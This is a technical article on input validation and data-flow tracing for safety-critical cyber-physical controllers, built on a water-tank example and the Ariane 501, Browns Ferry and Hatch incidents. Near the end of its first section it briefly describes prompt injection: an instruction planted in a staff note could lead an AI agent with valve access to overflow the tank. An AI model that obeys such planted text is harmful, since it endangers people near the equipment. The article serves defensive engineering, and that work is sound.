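# Keeping unvalidated data out of safety-critical control in cyber-physical systems

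## What goes wrong when unchecked data reaches a safety-critical controller

In a cyber-physical system, software reads sensors and drives physical equipment. Waterworks, cars, aircraft, power stations and factory robots all contain such systems. Much of the data the software acts on, such as a technician's note, a diagnostic code or a sales forecast, was produced for some other use. This is usually harmless, but it becomes dangerous when the data reaches a safety-critical component, a part whose wrong output can injure people or cause serious damage. There, an error in a number can move a valve or a rocket nozzle, and nobody can undo that movement. The general defence is input validation, which means checking before use that data has the form, meaning, origin and age that the software using it assumes.

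### The control loop, and a water tank as the example

The basic unit of these systems is the control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (programmable systems that act on the physical world). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the desired value, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, carries out the command. The sensor then measures the resulting change in the process, and the cycle repeats at intervals that range from a few milliseconds to a few minutes, depending on the plant. Operators can also change setpoints and parameters on their screens, and maintenance staff have diagnostic tools, so sensors are not the only route by which data can reach a controller.

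Take a tank with vertical walls and a cross-section of 4 m², which overflows when the water stands at 5.0 m. Its inlet valve admits at most 0.02 m³/s. The level rises at a speed equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the cross-section, so with the outlet shut and the inlet fully open it rises at 0.02 / 4 = 0.005 m/s. That is 5 mm/s, and no physical event inside these limits can make it rise faster. From 4.0 m the water needs at least 200 seconds to reach the rim. Assume that an overflow can injure people or wreck equipment nearby, which makes the controller of the inlet valve safety-critical. It receives six inputs:

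| Input | What it is |
|---|---|
| Level | Height of the water, from a sensor in the tank |
| Flow | Rate of inflow, from a meter at the inlet |
| Setpoint | The level that the operator wants |
| Maintenance flag | A yes/no value that a technician sets while working on the tank |
| Free-text note | Remarks typed by staff |
| Demand forecast | Expected water use, from a computer on the office network |

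The controller could hold the level with only the first three inputs. The other three were added for convenience, as such inputs usually are. Using the forecast is already hard to reconcile with NIST's advice to separate office and control networks and let no traffic pass directly between them.

### The safety domain and integrity levels

To decide which of these inputs the controller may rely on, safety engineers start from the safety function. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to IEC 61508, the general standard in this field, describes a safety function as something a system must do to keep risk at an accepted level (IEC, 2004). For the tank, it is "close the inlet valve before the water reaches 5.0 m". The safety function includes everything that helps carry it out, from the sensor through the control logic and communication links to the actuator, along with any critical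 action by a human operator.

The safety domain consists of the components and data that engineers have developed and checked to the standard that the safety function requires. Non-safety data is data produced outside that domain, or inside it for another purpose. The demand forecast is non-safety data because it comes from outside the domain. The free-text note is also non-safety data, even if a technician types it on the controller's own panel, because it wasn't written to control a valve. The setpoint and the maintenance flag are harder to classify because their status depends on who can write to them and how.

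An integrity level grades how far engineers may rely on a component or data item for safety. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. They measure safety integrity, which Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* defines as the probability that a safety-related system satisfactorily performs its safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 means a rate between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million hours, and each higher level cuts the rate by a factor of ten.

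A hazard analysis determines what a safety function must do, and a risk assessment determines how reliably it must do it, which sets its safety integrity level (SIL). In IEC's example, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, and when somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the system must stop the blade within one second, at SIL 2. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, according to the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US transport department. Its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding, and below them is a class called QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. The level depends on the severity of the harm, the exposure to the hazard and how well the driver can still control the situation.

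Under IEC 61508, if a single system performs several safety functions with different safety integrity levels, the requirements of the highest level apply to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent of each other. The same reasoning applies within a single program. If the program that closes the tank's inlet valve also parses staff notes, a fault in the note parser can stop the valve from closing, so the parser should either get the same scrutiny as the valve logic or be moved out of that program.

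The safety engineer Leveson, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, calls it misguided to assign safety levels to software components in isolation from a particular use, because a component that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another. IEC's guide is close to her view, since it assigns the level to a safety function and states that safety can't be determined without considering the whole system and its environment. Her criticism does apply to the common habit of reusing a component in a new system because of its good record, without analyzing whether it is safe there. Ariane 5 is the standard example of the damage this can cause.

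### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 m. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which works out the launcher's attitude and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers. The rocket carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby, and each contained its own computer. A separate on-board computer (the controller) read data from the active system (the sensor) and steered the engine nozzles (the actuators).

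The trouble on Ariane 5 flight 501 began with an alignment function that did not need to be running after lift-off. Before lift-off, an inertial unit has to find the directions of gravity and north, and this alignment assumes that the launcher is standing still at a known place. On Ariane 4, the predecessor, the engineers let the alignment continue for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode, so that if a hold stopped the countdown in its last seconds, the crew could restart it without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets could share software. On flight 501, the alignment was therefore still running some 30 seconds after lift-off, and its filters treated the rocket's real motion as sensor errors.

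The alignment computed a value called the horizontal bias, which grows with horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the value stayed below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit 36.7 seconds after the start of main engine ignition.

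The engineers knew from an analysis of the code that conversion could fail for seven variables. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias. The processor's 80% workload target discouraged extra checks, and the engineers judged that these three variables were physically limited or had a large margin. That judgement was wrong for the horizontal bias. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test it, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

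The failed conversion raised a software exception. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by signaling the failure on the databus, storing the circumstances in memory and shutting down its processor. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit failed the same way about 0.05 seconds later because the two were identical and received the same input. The active unit then put a diagnostic bit pattern on the databus, and the on-board computer used it as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their extreme position to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees against the airflow, the boosters separated from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired as it should.

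No component in this chain had worn out or broken. Leveson argues that this is normal, because in most software-related accidents the software operates as specified and the harm comes from the way sound parts interact. The computer scientist Le Lann argues further that the errors the Board identified are only consequences of faults in system engineering. He allows that a good software method might, with luck, have led someone to ask under what conditions the alignment function should be available, or what range of values the horizontal velocity could take. The Board's findings give his view considerable support, because the decision to leave out the trajectory was an agreement between organisations, which careful coding would not have reversed.

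A range check on the horizontal bias would probably have saved this flight, but it would have left the useless alignment function running inside the unit that the rocket depended on for its attitude. The Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight that the flight does not need. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), which announced the findings, lists that switch-off among the corrections.

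### Four kinds of fault

"Bad data" covers several problems, and a check that stops one can be useless against another. It helps to sort them by what the receiver needs to know to detect them.

**Malformed data** does not fit the format or range that the receiving software can handle. The horizontal bias was malformed when the software converted it. In the tank example, a malformed level message would contain letters instead of a number. This fault is the easiest to detect because the receiver needs only its own specification and no information about the water. Detecting it does not guarantee safety, though. The software on Ariane 501 detected the fault and raised an exception, but the prescribed response to that exception caused the loss of the rocket.

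**Well-formed but false data** passes every format check but misstates the world. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a likely example. Sensors in the lander's legs produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software most likely accepted the signals as a touchdown, cut the engines 40 m above the surface and let the craft hit the ground at 22 m/s. False data can also sit in a configuration file. In 1999 an engineer entered a wrong filter constant for a Titan/Centaur rocket, which reduced the measured roll rate to zero and left a military satellite in a useless orbit. In the tank, a level sensor stuck at 3.0 m keeps sending a well-formed number while the water rises to the rim. To catch the error, the controller needs a second source of information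 about the water.

**True data used for the wrong purpose** is the hardest of the four to catch, because the value is correct and inspecting it reveals nothing. It happened twice on Ariane 501: the accelerations that disrupted the alignment function were real, and the diagnostic pattern correctly reported that the unit had failed. In the tank, it could happen with the demand forecast. Suppose the office correctly predicts that customers will draw 0.02 m³/s this evening, but the controller treats the figure as the present outflow and opens the inlet to match. If nobody is drawing water yet, the level climbs at 5 mm/s. This can be prevented only by recording what the number is for or by having a rule that keeps it away from the valve.

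**Data that harms by its volume or timing** may be accurate and meant for the purpose, but arrive too late or in such quantity that the receiver stops working. A level reading that is 100 seconds old can be half a metre too low. In the best-documented case of excessive volume, Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama lost both of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor on 19 August 2006. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, as their procedures required. The NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007), a notice from the US nuclear regulator to plant operators, attributes the pump failure to excessive traffic on the plant's internal network, which froze the pump controllers. Every device on such a network has to spend time reading each broadcast packet, even one that concerns another device. Later tests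 confirmed that the plant's 10-megabit network could carry enough traffic to freeze the controllers.

Equipment classed as non-safety can still create a hazard when it fails. The controllers that froze at Browns Ferry were all classed as non-safety, but their failure put the reactor into a state of high power and low flow, in which the core can become unstable, and left the safety systems to deal with it.

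Some cases fit more than one of the four kinds. The diagnostic word on Ariane 501 was correct diagnostic data that became false when read as the rocket's attitude. The thruster data for the Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999, was correct in English units, but the trajectory software expected metric units. In such cases, an engineer can skip the classification and ask which piece of knowledge the receiver lacked (the unit, the purpose, the true state of the process, or the age of the data), then supply it.

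### Accident and attack on the same path

The operator of Browns Ferry never established where the traffic came from. The Register (2007) reported that a water-treatment controller on the same network appeared to be responsible, but the NRC noted that, according to the manufacturer, this controller's failure was probably another symptom. A spokesman told The Register that the network had no outside connection, and nothing in the record points to an attack. But an intruder who had reached the network could have disabled the pumps with the same flood of traffic, and the pump controllers could not have distinguished the attack from a malfunction. In a reply to Congress, the NRC (2007) discussed its rules on cyber attack and the Browns Ferry malfunction together. The firewalls that the plant installed afterwards address both problems, since a firewall can limit the amount of traffic and also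 detect malicious packets.

Engineers have not always considered safety and security together. According to IEC's guide, IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised persons damaging or impairing functional safety. An engineer can therefore follow the standard without checking who else can write to the level field.

Unlike a stuck sensor, an attacker can adapt to a new check. If the controller rejects any level that rises faster than 5 mm/s, an attacker who finds out will forge a level that hovers around 3.0 m with a little realistic noise, which passes the check every time while the tank fills. A check's record of catching accidental errors is therefore weak evidence that it will catch deliberate ones. An attacker can also choose an input that no accident would make dangerous. The tank's free-text notes are harmless to a conventional controller that only stores them, but if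 an AI agent reads them and can operate the valve, it may follow an instruction planted in a note. This attack is known as prompt injection.

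## Tracing which data can influence a safety-critical command

An engineer assessing whether a planted note or a wrong forecast can overflow the tank first has to know whether that input can reach the valve. Drawings and interface documents are a poor guide because they show only the intended routes. Backward tracing starts at the command and follows the actual program upstream until every influence is traced to a source, such as a sensor, a keyboard, a file or another computer.

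### From the valve back to the sources

Suppose the tank's controller repeats these nine lines every second, with levels in metres and flows in m³/s:

```
1  if maintenance:
2      h = last_h               # sensor out of service: keep the old level
3  else:
4      h = level
5  h10 = h + 10 * flow / 4      # level expected in 10 seconds
6  inflow = 0.01 * (setpoint - h10) + forecast
7  set_valve(inflow)            # the valve admits 0 to 0.02
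8  last_h = h
9  save(note)
```

Line 6 requests 0.01 m³/s for every metre that the expected level lies below the setpoint. It then adds the forecast, which the programmer took to be the water that customers are drawing now. The trace goes like this:

1. List the hazardous commands, including commands that fail to come or come late. For the tank, these are opening the inlet valve, or not closing it, when the water is near the rim.
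2. Find each line that issues such a command. Write down every value it uses, every condition that decides whether it runs, and every resource it needs to run on time.
3. Do the same for each item written down, until only sources remain. Include values left over from earlier cycles.
4. Grade each source by integrity level, for the use that this command makes of it.
5. Mark every place where data enters a calculation of a higher grade than its own. At each mark, either remove the flow, check the data, or bring the source up to the higher standard.

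Line 7 issues the command and depends on line 6, which uses the setpoint, the forecast and `h10`. Line 5 computes `h10` from the flow and `h`, and `h` comes from line 4 or line 2, depending on the maintenance flag. The value on line 2 comes from line 8 of the previous cycle, so if the flag stays on, it may be a level that the sensor measured hours ago. The command therefore depends on five of the six inputs. The sixth, the note, can also influence the command, although it seems to play no part.

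Step 4 includes the words "for the use that this command makes of it" because a good device can produce data that is unfit for a particular purpose. The diagnostic word on Ariane 501, for example, came from a unit as critical as any other on board. An engineer who grades devices instead of data items will miss data flows like this one.

A trace also shows how much influence each input has. With a setpoint of 4.0 m, a forecast of 0.02 m³/s and nobody drawing water, line 6 reduces the inflow to zero only at 6.0 m, a metre above the rim, and a tank that starts at 4.0 m overflows in under five minutes. The flow meter, if it reads within its range, can shift the expected level by at most 10 × 0.02 / 4 = 0.05 m.

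### Values, branches, time and memory

The forecast affects the opening through its value, so a larger number on line 6 means a wider opening. Most people look for this kind of influence first, and a text search for the variable's name will usually find it.

The maintenance flag acts through a branch condition. Its value doesn't appear in any formula, but it determines whether `h` is a current measurement or a stored one. If a technician sets the flag when the level is 3.0 m and forgets to clear it, with a setpoint of 4.0 m, no forecast and no outflow, the valve stays about half open and the tank overflows in about 14 minutes, while all the numbers in the formula look reasonable.

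The note can affect the valve command through timing and memory. If line 9 waits for an office file server that has stopped responding, the program never gets back to line 1 and the valve stays where line 7 last put it. With the water at 2.0 m and a setpoint of 4.0 m, the valve is left almost fully open, and the water reaches the rim in about ten minutes. Putting `save(note)` after the valve command doesn't help, because the next command still has to wait for it. The note can also change the setpoint if the program reserves 80 characters for the note, stores the setpoint right after them, and doesn't enforce the limit. A longer note then overwrites the setpoint.

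So step 2 has to cover processor time, memory, network capacity, files and power supplies as well as variables. The network whose traffic froze the pump controllers at Browns Ferry served "a very large number of controllers and devices", a spokesman told The Register. Duplicating a component doesn't necessarily remove this influence. The water-treatment controller that failed at the same time was a dual redundant system, according to the regulator's notice as quoted by OODA Loop. If the traffic brought it down too, the redundancy didn't protect it. The usual remedy for shared memory and processor time is a partition, which reserves a share of each for one program.

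### How a display field acquires a control use

A technician's flag can gain the ability to overflow a tank through several separate changes, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the flag began as a lamp on the operator's screen, meaning "someone is working here". Technicians cleaning the level sensor then set off false alarms, so a programmer used the flag to silence them. Later the valve began to swing whenever the sensor hung in the air, so another programmer added line 2. Each change solved a real problem, but together they turned the flag from information into a control input, while its name, its entry in the interface document and its unprotected switch stayed the same.

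The defence is to list every place where code reads the field and to redo the list after each change, since the field's description may stay the same. The same applies at the other end of the connection, where a computer installed to monitor a control system may also be able to write to it.

Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically from full power on 7 March 2008. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reports that an engineer from Southern Company, which ran the plant's technology operations, had installed a software update on a computer on the business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the primary control systems, and the update was designed to synchronise data between the two. When the computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system. The engineer did not know that the update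 worked across both networks. Company technicians had discovered that traffic could pass both ways during a search for security weaknesses, but they had not yet corrected the problem. After the shutdown, engineers physically removed the connections between the affected servers.

The accounts differ on what happened next. Krebs writes that the safety systems mistook the missing data for a drop in the cooling water, and Nuclear Engineering International similarly describes values that briefly went to zero. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records a real loss of feedwater, the water pumped into the reactor vessel, and a real fall in level. The reactor shut down when the water was 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark. Emergency injection started at 35 inches below zero and restored the level after it had fallen to about 60 inches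 below zero, some 90 inches above the top of the fuel.

The regulator's record is more trustworthy on the water level because it dates from that day and gives the readings, but it does not establish why the feedwater was lost. The reset data may have made ordinary control equipment cut off the feedwater, and the safety systems may then have reacted correctly to a true measurement. This explanation would fit everything, but it is an inference, as none of the three accounts describes that link.

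If this account is right, the office data affected the safety system indirectly, through equipment outside the safety domain that changed the water level. An analyst who traced only the safety system's inputs would have found working water-level sensors and no office data. Step 1 therefore has to include commands from non-safety equipment that can push the process towards its limits. These commands matter even when the safety system brings the process under control. At Hatch, the flow from one emergency injection system oscillated until operators took manual control. The consultant Joe Weiss told Krebs that any automatic shutdown challenges the safety systems, and that something could always go wrong.

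### Biba's integrity rules

The marks in step 5 follow a rule that Kenneth Biba formalised in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security at the time was mostly about secrecy, but Biba was concerned with sabotage. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes that everybody may read. Many unimportant programs consult it, but emergency logistics also depend on it, so hardly anybody should be able to change it.

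The model has subjects, which are active elements such as running programs, and objects, which are passive stores of data. A function il gives each of them an integrity level. In the strict version of the policy these levels stay fixed, and three rules apply:

- A subject s may observe an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- A subject s may modify an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
- A subject s₁ may invoke a subject s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

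A program may not read data below its own level, write data above it, or call a more trusted program. Biba defines observation and modification more broadly than everyday usage does. Observing information means testing it in a way that leads to a choice between distinct states, so reading a flag in a branch condition counts. Biba treats invocation as a special case of modification because a call changes the state of the program that receives it. A low-grade program that can trigger the valve routine at the wrong moment therefore influences the valve even if it passes no data.

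The rules guarantee that information never flows to a higher integrity level. Suppose subject s₁ reads object o₁ and writes o₂, then s₂ reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on. The first two rules give il(o₂) ≤ il(s₁) ≤ il(o₁), then il(o₃) ≤ il(s₂) ≤ il(o₂). The same holds at every later step, so the last object cannot have a higher level than the first. For the tank, no series of harmless-looking transfers can carry the office forecast into a valve command with a higher integrity level than the forecast.

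A level in Biba's scheme consists of a class, such as secret, and a set of compartments for functional areas, such as logistics or budget control. Level A is below or equal to level B only if A's class is no higher than B's and B has all of A's compartments. Compartments can therefore express purpose. If the Ariane steering program is in an "attitude" compartment and the diagnostic word is in a "diagnosis" compartment, neither level is below the other, even with equal classes, so the program is not allowed to read the word.

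MITRE also describes a more permissive version, the low-water-mark policy, in which a subject may read anything but sinks to the level of the lowest object it has read:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

Biba proves the same guarantee for it but concedes that it has "rather disagreeable behavior". A subject can lock itself out of the objects it needs for its own work and must then be restarted to regain access. This would be dangerous on the tank, because a controller that read the forecast would drop to the integrity level of the office network and could no longer command the valve, even to close it.

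In another variant, an object's integrity level also drops when a low-level subject writes to it. Biba rejects this policy for running a computer because everything may end up at the lowest level, and because the policy only makes improper changes apparent without preventing them. But making them apparent is what someone tracing data on paper needs. Applying the policy to the nine lines lowers the valve command to the grade of the office forecast on line 6. Provenance labels for AI agents keep a similar record while the system runs.

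The mechanism that enforces a rule must also be able to separate the data that the rule treats differently. Biba gives the example of a policy about parts of a file, which a mechanism that controls access only to whole files cannot enforce. Likewise, a firewall that accepts or blocks whole messages cannot separate a forecast from a setpoint when the office computer sends both in one message.

The model does not check whether the trusted parts are right. Biba assumes that somebody has already established that a subsystem performs properly, and he leaves its internal errors to program verification. A level sensor with a high integrity grade can therefore be stuck at 3.0 m without breaking any of his rules.

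### Letting checked data rise in grade

Almost no useful controller can follow the strict rules everywhere. An operator has to be able to change the setpoint, and the operator's screen is usually a commercial computer that wasn't developed to the standard of the valve program. Software updates and calibration values also tend to come from lower-grade machines. Totel, Blanquart and colleagues (1998) argue in *Supporting multiple levels of criticality* that concentrating validation on the most critical components is more efficient than bringing everything up to the highest level. This works only if leftover design faults in the less critical software cannot corrupt the critical parts. Their policy assigns each software object an integrity level but, unlike Biba's strict rules, lets data move to a higher level after a check or through replication. A companion paper, *Integrity management in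 GUARDS* (Totel, Beus-Dukic and colleagues, 1998), concerns a fault-tolerant computer architecture in which applications of different criticality run side by side.

On the tank, a check could be a small routine that reads the setpoint from the operator's screen and passes it on only if it is no higher than 4.5 m. The routine needs the same grade as the valve program, because a fault in it would let a bad value through. Passing the check raises the setpoint's grade only for preventing an overflow. The value remains as doubtful as before for any other purpose, because an operator who wanted 2.5 m but typed 4.2 m would still get 4.2 m.

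Inputs that pass their separate checks can also be unsafe in combination. A false forecast of 0.008 m³/s raises the level at which the inflow stops by 0.8 m. With the setpoint at 4.0 m, the inflow stops at 4.8 m and the tank does not overflow, so a forecast limit of 0.008 m³/s would be safe at that setpoint. With the setpoint at 4.5 m, which is also within its limit, the water would have to reach 5.3 m before the valve shut. The check therefore has to cover the sum on line 6, where the trace shows that the two inputs are combined.

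Replication means taking the same information from several low-grade sources and accepting it if they agree. Its value depends on the sources failing independently. Three copies of a forecast from one office database will still agree when the database is wrong, so they don't protect the tank from that error. Ariane 501's standby unit gave no protection for the same reason, since it was identical to the active unit and failed in the same way.

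### Tracing with static analysis

Engineers can trace a nine-line program by hand, but for a larger one they can use static analysis, in which a tool examines the source code without running it. For each place the program reads a variable, the tool finds every statement that might have written the value. For `h` on line 5, those statements are on lines 2 and 4, and for `last_h` on line 2, the statement is on line 8. The tool follows these links backwards to the inputs. To detect the maintenance flag's influence, it must also record which conditions decide whether each statement runs.

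*Static Analysis to Enforce Safe Value Flow in Embedded Control Systems* (Kowshik, Rosu and Sha, 2006) deals with control systems that mix critical, or core, components with less critical ones. In one example, a passenger jet's navigation system sends the distance to the destination to the entertainment system. Data flowing in that direction is harmless under Biba's rules, but there is a danger that a failure in the entertainment system affects navigation. The paper points out that an implementation mistake can easily defeat a design that rules this out. Its static analysis tool, SafeFlow, therefore searches the core components' code for places that use non-core data without a check.

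A tool of this kind can't determine from the code alone which inputs are low-grade or which test is good enough. Engineers have to supply that knowledge, typically as annotations, and a wrong annotation hides a real fault. If somebody marks the forecast as checked because the program confirms that it is a number, the tool will accept line 6. The tool can also raise false alarms, because it considers paths that the program never takes. For example, if the program uses the forecast only when a site setting is on, the tool may report the flow even though this site always has the setting off. An engineer then has to show why the path is impossible, and look again if the setting changes.

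Influence through memory needs separate treatment. A tool that follows assignments will miss the overlong note's effect on the setpoint, because no statement in the tank's program assigns one to the other. *Ensuring Code Safety Without Runtime Checks for Real-Time Control Systems* (Kowshik, Dhurjati and Adve, 2002) addresses this with Control-C, essentially a restricted subset of C. It allows pointers, arrays and some dynamic memory allocation, but limits them so that a tool can verify memory safety before the program runs, under certain assumptions about the system. The program then needs no extra checks on memory operations while it runs, which helps when a controller has little time to spare.

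Later tools come from security work. Embedded Computing Design's *Protecting Against Tainted Data in Embedded Apps with Static Analysis* (2018) describes taint analysis, which treats input as potentially hazardous, or "tainted", and follows it to the sensitive parts of the code. It is concerned with hostile users who send data over an input channel. For safety work, the engineer has to mark internal sources as well as outside channels, because a diagnostic value from a trusted neighboring unit can be just as unfit to control the valve. Other tools track taint while the program runs, but without special hardware they slow it down considerably.

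Static analysis also covers only the code it is given. The path at Hatch crossed from one network to another and, if the inference above is right, continued through the feedwater. No analysis of the safety system's source code would have shown that path. Analysts have to add network connections and the physical process to the trace by hand.

### The tank's six inputs

The table gives the result for the tank. "High" means the source belongs to the safety domain. The last column applies when the outlet is shut.

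| Input | Enters at | Influence | Source and grade | What a bad input can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Line 4 | Value | Tank sensor, high | Stuck at 3.0 m: overflow |
| Flow | Line 5 | Value | Inlet meter, high | Shift the expected level by at most 0.05 m |
| Setpoint | Line 6 | Value | Operator's screen, low | At 5.5 m: overflow |
| Maintenance flag | Line 1 | Branch | Technician's switch, low | Left on at 3.0 m: overflow in about 14 minutes |
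| Free-text note | Line 9 | Time, memory | Staff keyboards, low | Stop the program or overwrite other data |
| Demand forecast | Line 6 | Value | Office network, lowest | False 0.02 m³/s: overflow from 4.0 m in under 5 minutes |

The forecast and the maintenance flag need attention first. The level sensor can do as much damage, but its grade matches its use, and its readings need to be compared with other measurements. The setpoint is necessary, but a limit on it removes most of the danger. Moving the note from the valve program to a separate program stops it from affecting the valve, provided that the two programs don't share memory or wait for each other.

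The forecast has the lowest grade of the six and goes straight into the valve formula, which can work without it. Deleting it from line 6 will make the level settle about 2 m below the setpoint when customers draw the full 0.02 m³/s. A slow correction computed from the level alone can recover most of that drop, and in the meantime a low tank is a smaller problem than an overflowing one.

The maintenance flag needs the same grade as the level sensor for as long as line 2 stays in the program. The flag can replace the level reading, and without a current level the controller cannot detect errors in any of the other inputs. The flag is easier to overlook because it holds only a yes or no and doesn't look like a measurement.

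## Writing acceptance rules for messages and fields

The valve program can't work without the tank's setpoint, which comes from a low-grade source. Every flow of this kind that remains after the trace needs an acceptance rule, a written list of conditions that a message must meet before the program uses any part of it. The receiver must be able to evaluate each condition as true or false using only the message and data it already holds. For example, a program can test "the setpoint is at least 0.5 m and at most 4.5 m" but not "the setpoint is reasonable".

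### The order of the checks

A receiver should check a message in this order:

1. Origin: the expected sender sent it, and sent it to this receiver.
2. Integrity: nothing changed on the way.
3. Sequence and age: it is the message now due, and it is recent enough.
4. Format: the whole message, to the last byte, fits the defined format.
5. Single fields: each has the right type and unit, holds a real number and lies within its range.
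6. Relations: the fields fit each other and the values that the controller already holds.
7. Operating mode: the present state of the system allows this message.

Each check relies on the ones before it. A range check on a corrupted number gives a meaningless result, and a unit code can't be read until the parser has established which byte holds it. The order also saves work, because a program that drops a stray message after four bytes can handle more of them than one that parses each to the end, though enough traffic will still stop either program.

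The origin check depends on the integrity check because corruption can alter the sender's number. The receiver can drop a message with the wrong number at once, but should accept the right number only after the message passes the integrity check. An intruder who knows the format can pass both checks by filling in the expected number and computing a matching checksum. A message authentication code prevents this because only a holder of the secret key can compute it, so it establishes both origin and integrity.

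### The black channel

Standards for industrial networks cover the first three checks in the most detail. IEC 61784-3, *Industrial communication networks* (2021), builds on the black channel, a network that designers assume is untrustworthy. Its cables, switches and ordinary communication software can be of any quality because the end points detect errors. Assessors then need to examine only the safety layer at each end, and safety messages can share the network with other traffic.

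The standard distinguishes eight communication errors. The OPC Foundation, which publishes the OPC UA protocol for data exchange between industrial machines, covers all eight in its safety layer with a running number, a time limit, a set of identifiers and a checksum. For the tank, the errors and the measures against them look like this:

| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | A level of 3.0 m arrives as 1.0 m | Checksum |
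| Unintended repetition | An old level arrives again | Running number, time limit |
| Incorrect sequence | Two levels arrive in the wrong order | Running number |
| Loss | A level never arrives | Running number, time limit |
| Unacceptable delay | A level arrives 100 seconds late | Time limit |
| Insertion | An extra message arrives from an unexpected source | Running number, identifiers |
| Masquerade | An ordinary message passes for a safety message | Identifiers, checksum, running number |
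| Addressing | A level meant for another tank's controller arrives | Identifiers |

In the OPC Foundation's design, the receiver starts each exchange by sending a request with a running number. The sender copies that number into its reply, along with the data, the identifiers and the checksum. The receiver can measure the time from request to reply on its own clock, so the two devices don't need synchronised clocks.

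Timing the reply also exposes a slowly growing delay, one of the examples IEC illustrates. If a network queue holds each level reading a few milliseconds longer than the last, the readings still arrive at almost regular intervals, so a receiver that times only the intervals will not detect that the data is getting older.

If the running number began at the same value after every restart, an old message stored in a router could match a new request. The OPC Foundation therefore requires the receiver to save its last number, start from a random 32-bit number, or use an equivalent solution. One of the sender's identifiers has 128 bits, at least 96 of them random, so two senders will practically never share it.

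The time limit must be long enough for messages to arrive and short enough to keep the process safe. According to the OPC Foundation, it should be at least the sum of the worst-case delays of the request, the sender, the reply and the receiver, since a shorter limit causes needless shutdowns. If the tank's network takes up to 0.2 seconds each way and each device takes up to one second, that sum is 2.4 seconds. The water level can rise by 5 mm/s, so if the safety analysis allows an error of 50 mm, a reading may be at most 10 seconds old. Any limit between 2.4 and 10 seconds is therefore acceptable for the level reading.

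IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025) restricts the safety layer, which is meant for links between controllers, to safety devices at both ends. The tank's operator uses a commercial computer, so the layer can't run there. Sequence numbers and checksums on the computer's messages still catch errors in transport, but a fault inside the computer can put a wrong setpoint into an otherwise valid message. Checks on the value itself have to catch that error.

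### What a 32-bit checksum is worth

A checksum is a number that the sender computes from the message and appends to it. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects the message if the results differ. Safety protocols typically use a cyclic redundancy check, which treats the message as a binary polynomial, divides it by a fixed generator polynomial and keeps the remainder. Many messages share the same remainder, so the check does not detect corruption that turns one of them into another.

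A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values. If corruption scrambles a message completely at random, the checksum still matches with a probability of 2⁻³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Whether that is low enough depends on how often corruption occurs and on how many failures the safety function can tolerate. For a function that works continuously, SIL 3 allows at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, and a common rule gives communication 1% of that, or 10⁻⁹ an hour. The tolerable rate of corrupted messages is then

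10⁻⁹ / 2⁻³² ≈ 4.3 per hour.

If the level sensor sends one message a second, about one in 840 may arrive corrupted. A network that bad would be rare, so the checksum looks more than sufficient, though the result depends on several assumptions.

The calculation allocates the whole 1% to corruption on a single connection. Closing the tank's valve takes at least two connections, from the sensor to the controller and from the controller to the valve, which leaves each an allowance of about 2.1 corrupted messages an hour. Late and misdirected messages also use up part of the 1%, and IEC has designers add up error rates for timeliness, authenticity and data integrity. However, the calculation is cautious in counting every undetected error as dangerous, even one that shuts the inlet too early and harms nobody.

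The weakest assumption is the figure of 2⁻³². Real interference may flip only a few bits, in which case the chance of missing the error depends on the generator polynomial and the message length. The OPC Foundation calculated that, for its own polynomial, this chance never exceeds 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ at any relevant length and any bit error probability up to one half. That is nearly twice 2⁻³² and reduces the tolerable rate from 4.3 to 2.5 an hour. For some lengths that the protocol does not support, the chance exceeds the intended value by several orders of magnitude. IEC's 2021 edition dropped an approximate formula for this probability, partly because it could give optimistic results. An engineer therefore needs a value computed for the actual polynomial and message length.

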